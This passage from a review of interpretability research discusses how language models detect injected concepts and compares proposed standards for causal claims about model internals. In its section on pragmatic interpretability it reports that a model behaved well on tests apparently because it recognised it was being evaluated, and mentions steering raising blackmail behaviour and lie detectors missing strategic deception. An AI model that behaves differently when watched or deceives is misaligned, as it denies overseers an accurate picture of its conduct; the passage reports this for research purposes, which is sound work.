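These heads, too, respond to some concepts more than others. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current token, with a key at each earlier token, and copies more from tokens whose keys match the query. Zou and colleagues compared 100 concepts that the models located well with 100 that they located badly. The main change in the gate heads' keys was only 8% to 22% larger for the well-located concepts, but it matched the query 20% to 80% more strongly. This agrees with the finding that a vector's length is a poor guide to detection. The evidence is correlational, because Zou and colleagues did not alter the match between query and key to see whether accuracy changed.

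One experiment tested what the gate heads pass on by removing the five largest components of the change in each head's output. This cut accuracy on the well-located concepts from 48.3% to 5.1% in Qwen and from 83.7% to 13.5% in Gemma. In Llama, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 57.4%, so much of the signal there must take another route.

### Does attention matter?

Macar and colleagues found little role for attention. Replacing the output of any one attention layer barely changed detection, and none of the 50 attention heads that seemed most influential helped a probe distinguish detected concepts from undetected ones.

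The different tasks explain much of this conflict. In Lindsey's design, the vector is still being added at the token where the model begins its answer, so the feed-forward layers at that token can respond to it directly. Zou and colleagues added the vector at a single earlier token. Only attention can move information between tokens, so some attention heads had to matter in their task.

The methods also differ. Macar and colleagues intervened on one attention layer at a time, whereas Zou and colleagues changed 32 heads across several layers at once. When Zou and colleagues changed heads one at a time, most had almost no effect on accuracy, and the router heads had the largest effects. A search like that would have missed most of the gate heads. The probe test could also miss an essential head, because a head that passed on every injection equally well would not help predict which concepts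 the model detects.

Both accounts could therefore be right. Attention heads might bring information about the injection to the final token, where feed-forward parts turn it into an answer. Zou and colleagues did not study the feed-forward parts, and Macar and colleagues say the role of attention remains unclear. Injecting a concept at one early token of Gemma 3 27B and recording the gates in layer 45 would show whether the two circuits connect.

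Zou and colleagues also object that transcoders only approximate a network, so the features may not be units the network uses. That is a fair criticism of the claims about individual carriers and gates. It doesn't affect the finding that the feed-forward part of layer 45 matters, because that finding came from replacing the part's actual output.

### Self-monitoring or sensitivity to irregularity

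Finding a circuit doesn't settle whether the model represents its own state. Singh and colleagues draw an analogy with programming, where an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. They want evidence of a separate process in the model that obtains and uses such descriptions, and they cite the work on Gemma as a first step towards it.

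So far the Gemma circuit looks more like the ordinary program. Features for geology or interjections become more active, and a feature that favours "no" becomes less active. No step in this sequence has to represent the fact that someone altered the activations. Lindsey suggested that an anomaly detector might respond only to disturbances in certain directions. A large set of carriers, each sensitive to its own direction, fits that suggestion well.

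Zou and colleagues argue that their results count against a general anomaly detector, because random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors did not make the models name a position more often than usual. But they chose the 300 concepts that worked best from each model's English vocabulary, and they did not select the random vectors. Qwen named the right position on only 1.7% of trials for the concepts it located badly, compared with 0.8% for random vectors. The comparison is good evidence that a vector's length alone isn't enough to trigger detection, but it doesn't exclude a detector that responds only to certain directions.

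In another control, they replaced one of the ten words with the concept word and injected nothing. The models picked out that position on at most 11% of trials, so an out-of-place word doesn't have the same effect as an injection. But one more unrelated word in a list would hardly stand out. A stronger test would use Singh and colleagues' prompts, which told models that they were obsessed with a concept. If those prompts activated the same carriers and weakened the same gates as an injection, the circuit would be responding to something more general than altered activations.

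### The circuit on ordinary inputs

Models don't encounter concept injection during training, so whatever detects it must have developed for some other purpose, as Lindsey points out. Gemma's main gate feature is most active just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no", or before a negative answer to a question. It may therefore be part of the machinery the model uses to say "no" to anything, which injections may happen to disturb. But the examples that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading about what it does at other times. Researchers could check by swapping the gates' values between ordinary questions answered "yes" and ones answered "no". If the answers changed, the gates would have a role in ordinary answers too.

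The circuit's effect also depends on what else the model is processing. In the image experiment by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, the same model detected 44.7% of injections at layer 37 when shown a plain grey picture, but 15.3% when shown a picture of an unrelated object. When shown an object, it detected about 45% of injections at layer 33. Tracing the gates under these conditions would show whether the object keeps the default "no" strong or whether the signal fails to reach the gates.

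There is little evidence so far that the circuit supports self-knowledge more broadly. Macar and colleagues had trained an extra vector that made Gemma much better at reporting injected concepts. They tested whether it also helped Gemma recognise replies that someone else had written in its name. Gemma recognised 36.3% of these replies without the vector and 16.1% with it. The vector also made Gemma's answers shorter and more assertive, which may have caused some of the decline.

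## Proposed standards for causal claims

The field has no agreed standard for claims about mechanisms, so two researchers could accept every measurement from the Gemma experiments and still disagree about whether the model has a mechanism for detecting injected concepts. Several groups proposed standards in 2025 and 2026, which are easier to compare using a hypothetical result.

Suppose researchers build a "caution" vector from examples of careful and careless advice. When they add it at layer 16, a language model includes a safety warning when answering 60 of 200 new household questions. It includes no warnings without the vector, and adding the vector at other layers has no effect. The model always picks its most probable token, so it gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question under the same conditions. The researchers want to write that "the model represents caution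 at layer 16".

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three levels, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- Association: do certain activations tend to occur together with warnings?
- Intervention: does changing the activations change how often the model gives warnings?
- Counterfactual: would the model have given a warning on this particular question if its activations had been different?

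Evidence from one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher one. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a steering experiment establishes that the distribution of outputs, p(y | do(h := h + αv)), changes with the strength α, so the vector v can be used to control behaviour. Saying that the model represents the concept is a stronger claim, because it means that v corresponds to a variable the network uses to compute its answer. The vector might instead mix several concepts, exploit a shortcut, or be one of many that work equally well. For the stronger claim, Joshi and colleagues would want to see v work on other kinds of prompt and act through a limited part of the activations. Ideally, its effects would also combine with the network's other computations as a proposed algorithm predicts.

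By this standard, the researchers who studied caution can report that adding the vector raised the rate of warnings on household questions from 0% to 30%. Because they ran every question with and without the vector, they can also say that it caused the warning on each of the 60 questions that gained one, but they can't yet say that the model represents caution.

Researchers would also have to state the quantity they estimated, the class of interventions they used and the rival hypotheses that their evidence does not rule out. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the last requirement with two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although one is magnetised. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if all the careful examples used to build a steering vector were also more formal, steering with that vector could not separate caution from formality.

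Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often papers overstate their evidence. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the initial coding. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest a higher level than the method supported. Excusing conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowered the figure to 47.0%. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

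These percentages are uncertain. When seven language models coded the same claims, the share with overstated wording ranged from 34% to 66%. Opus 4.5 got 42% when it repeated the task with a fixed prompt. The coding rules also conflict with Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors. The rules treat "the model encodes X" as a counterfactual claim, while the checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, so the same sentence could pass under one and fail under the other. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures how readers might interpret the wording and doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

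### Disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, are less concerned with levels than with the reasons for believing that an experiment singles out one mechanism. They would have authors do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
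3. List the assumptions behind it in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the conclusion changes without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusion if key assumptions failed.

Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". A high faithfulness score, for example, measures what happened when researchers intervened on a circuit, but it is not a reason to favour the proposed mechanism over a rival that would have produced the same score.

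Lin and Liu provide templates for four methods, but ordinary steering vectors are not among them. For the caution vector, the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Possible check | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The vector changes caution and nothing else that leads to warnings | Rebuild it from examples matched for length, tone and topic | Something in the vector produces warnings |
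| The effect runs through parts that ordinary questions also use | Patch activations between ordinary risky and harmless questions | The vector can control warnings, perhaps by an unnatural route |
| Warnings are a good measure of caution | Check whether the steered model also gives safer advice | The vector affects warnings only |

Lin and Liu audited ten papers they chose themselves, with a single coder. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. None ran a test that could have falsified an assumption, though three offered a partial check. Five presented a validation measure as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, and three more did so in part.

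In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers. They again recorded no dedicated section on assumptions, and they found validation substituted for identification in 19 or 26 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, and an abstract can hardly show that the body of a paper lacks a numbered section on assumptions. The evidence about what papers leave out of their main text therefore comes mostly from the first ten papers.

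The two coders also agreed on only 57% of papers about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. They scored 0.26 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu argue that this supports their case, because clear disclosures would have been easy to recognise. The low agreement could equally mean that the coding rules were vague or that the abstracts contained too little to judge.

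The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu's best argument comes from economics, where researchers still dispute whether a policy caused an effect, but can criticize the assumptions stated in the original paper. Lin and Liu accept the risk that the norm will produce boilerplate, and want reviewers to reject perfunctory lists. Their fourth requirement makes token compliance easy, since one sentence about what would count against an assumption is enough. Even so, other researchers would know from that sentence which experiment to run.

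### Judging an interpretation by its use

Pragmatists doubt that the field most needs better accounts of internal evidence. Neel Nanda and colleagues set out this view in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now measured progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a goal about future models.

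Their argument draws on their disappointing experience with sparse autoencoders, on which they spent much of 2024. In hindsight, they thought they had relied too much on how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations. They learned little about what the method was good for from better reconstruction scores, and more from testing it on tasks. For instance, they had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false.

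Their main example of success is a steering experiment. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests was 0%, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers could learn from this that the 0% was misleading without knowing the full mechanism.

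The Google DeepMind team themselves point out a gap in this reasoning. The vector might have contained concepts related to misalignment and created the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They think this is unlikely but say that researchers must check for it. To do so, researchers have to find out what the vector contains and how it produces its effect, so the practical conclusion depends on the kind of causal claim that the other standards apply to.

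A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change of priorities, and it now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, which makes monitoring their activations more urgent. Another is the need to investigate why models have misbehaved in particular incidents. Such investigations ask what would have happened on one occasion if something had been different, which is a question at the highest level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, so more practical work can require stronger causal evidence.

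A pragmatist would first ask what the caution vector is for. A 30% success rate might be useful if the warnings appear on the questions that need them and a line in the prompt doesn't work better. If the aim is to understand the model, the researchers should make a prediction about its behaviour, such as that subtracting the vector will remove the warnings it normally gives about mixing cleaning products.

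Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is weak evidence about other situations unless it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy and fail the real goal. They too cite the failure of classifiers built on sparse autoencoders. They argue that the training data had not determined which features should carry over to new data, and that a theory of identification makes such failures predictable. But they say that testing the framework's predictions in advance remains future work; so far, researchers have learned of these failures by trying the tasks.

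Pragmatists also risk optimising the wrong thing. The Google DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, calls this the main risk of the approach. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which is more hostile, argues that when researchers pursue both understanding and measurable results, the results crowd out the understanding.

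Others think the pragmatists gave up too early. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but that ordinary architectural improvements raised the interpretable share to 99% or more. If this holds for language models, tracing mechanisms may be more feasible than the pragmatists expect, though researchers would still have to work out how the neurons interact.

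### What makes an explanation good

Philosophers of science use the term "explanatory virtues" for qualities, such as simplicity and breadth, that make one explanation better than another. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) emphasises compression. A good explanation exploits regularities, so that a short description can reproduce the observations and predict new ones. A list of the 60 questions on which the caution vector works does not compress the observations. The rule "it works on questions that mention a chemical or a blade" would, if true, replace the list and predict which new questions the vector will work on.

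A short rule can predict a network's answers and still misdescribe how the network reaches them, so compression isn't enough to establish a mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. For example, a program that multiplies 6 by 4 by adding 6 four times and one that looks the answer up in a table are behaviourally faithful accounts of each other, but not explanatorily faithful ones, because their intermediate steps differ.

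The proposed standards also require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be falsifiable and to describe a continuous causal chain from input to output. The claim "Layer 16 has something to do with caution" meets neither requirement, because almost any result would fit it and it omits what happens before and after layer 16. A falsifiable version would name the later parts of the network that use the layer 16 vector and predict that the model stops giving warnings when researchers block those parts.

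It is hard to decide what an explanation should match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suppose that each model has an ideal explanation in terms of its learned structures and argue that this explanation is unique. Joshi and colleagues expect evidence to narrow the candidates only to a group of explanations that researchers can't distinguish with the available experiments. The small networks with dozens of working circuits support this more modest aim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do accept that the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for, which brings them closer to the pragmatists. A safety guarantee needs a precise explanation, even though a rough one may be enough to steer a model.

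### Whether control is evidence of representation

All four proposals would let the caution researchers say that the vector changes the rate of warnings, and all favor predictions that could fail. They disagree most about what more the researchers can claim. The Google DeepMind team rate "Steering with this vector made from eval-related prompts increases blackmail behavior" as better evidence than a report that an autoencoder feature is causally meaningful and appears to represent awareness of evaluation. Joshi and colleagues hold that such steering establishes control, but that calling the vector a representation requires further assumptions.

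Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a test between these positions. Following earlier work by Harding, they say that activations represent a property if they meet three conditions:

- They carry information about the property, so a probe can detect it.
- The model uses that information, so removing it harms performance.
- The activations can misrepresent the property, so patching the information into another input makes the model more likely to treat that input as having the property.

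The caution result is relevant mainly to the third condition, and it is incomplete evidence even for that, because adding a warning isn't the same as mistaking a harmless question for a risky one. To meet all three conditions, the researchers would need a probe and two further interventions. Under Joshi and colleagues' coding rules, "represents" would still count as a counterfactual claim, so the same evidence could meet one standard and fail the other.

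Pragmatists and their critics would disagree less if "evidence" didn't have to mean proof. Suppose a result like the caution researchers' would occur in 60% of cases where a model represents the concept and 30% of cases where it doesn't. If the odds of representation were even beforehand, the result would raise them to two to one. Now suppose the vector also beats matched controls and works on other kinds of question, and that this whole set of results would occur in 50% of cases where the model represents the concept and 5% of cases where it doesn't. Even odds would then become ten to one. Pragmatists are therefore right to count control as evidence of representation. The strength of that evidence depends on how easily something else could have produced the same control, so their critics are right that a success rate alone isn't enough to determine it.

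### What the standards would cost

Joshi and colleagues' checklist has seven short items, and the easiest way to satisfy it is to weaken the wording of a claim. Keeping the stronger wording requires new experiments and often new data, such as examples in which caution and formality vary separately. Automated checking is cheap but unreliable. In the pilot study, 1,468 judgements by language models cost about $139, but different models would have flagged very different numbers of claims.

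Meeting Lin and Liu's norm could require as little as a page of writing or as much as one experiment for each core assumption. The second assumption about the caution vector would probably take the most work to test, because single-site patching can miss interactions between components.

Researchers who take the pragmatic approach don't have to trace a mechanism, but they need a worthwhile task and a fair comparison with simpler methods. The Google DeepMind team aim to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, which protects researchers from months of fruitless work. A commenter on their post objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. The team agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expect that too many already do.

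Explanatory faithfulness takes the most work to meet, because it requires an account of every step between input and output. Even the refusal circuits that Cheng and colleagues found fall well short of that. A researcher with one vector and a 30% success rate could meet Lin and Liu's norm in the same paper, but meeting this standard would take a separate research project.
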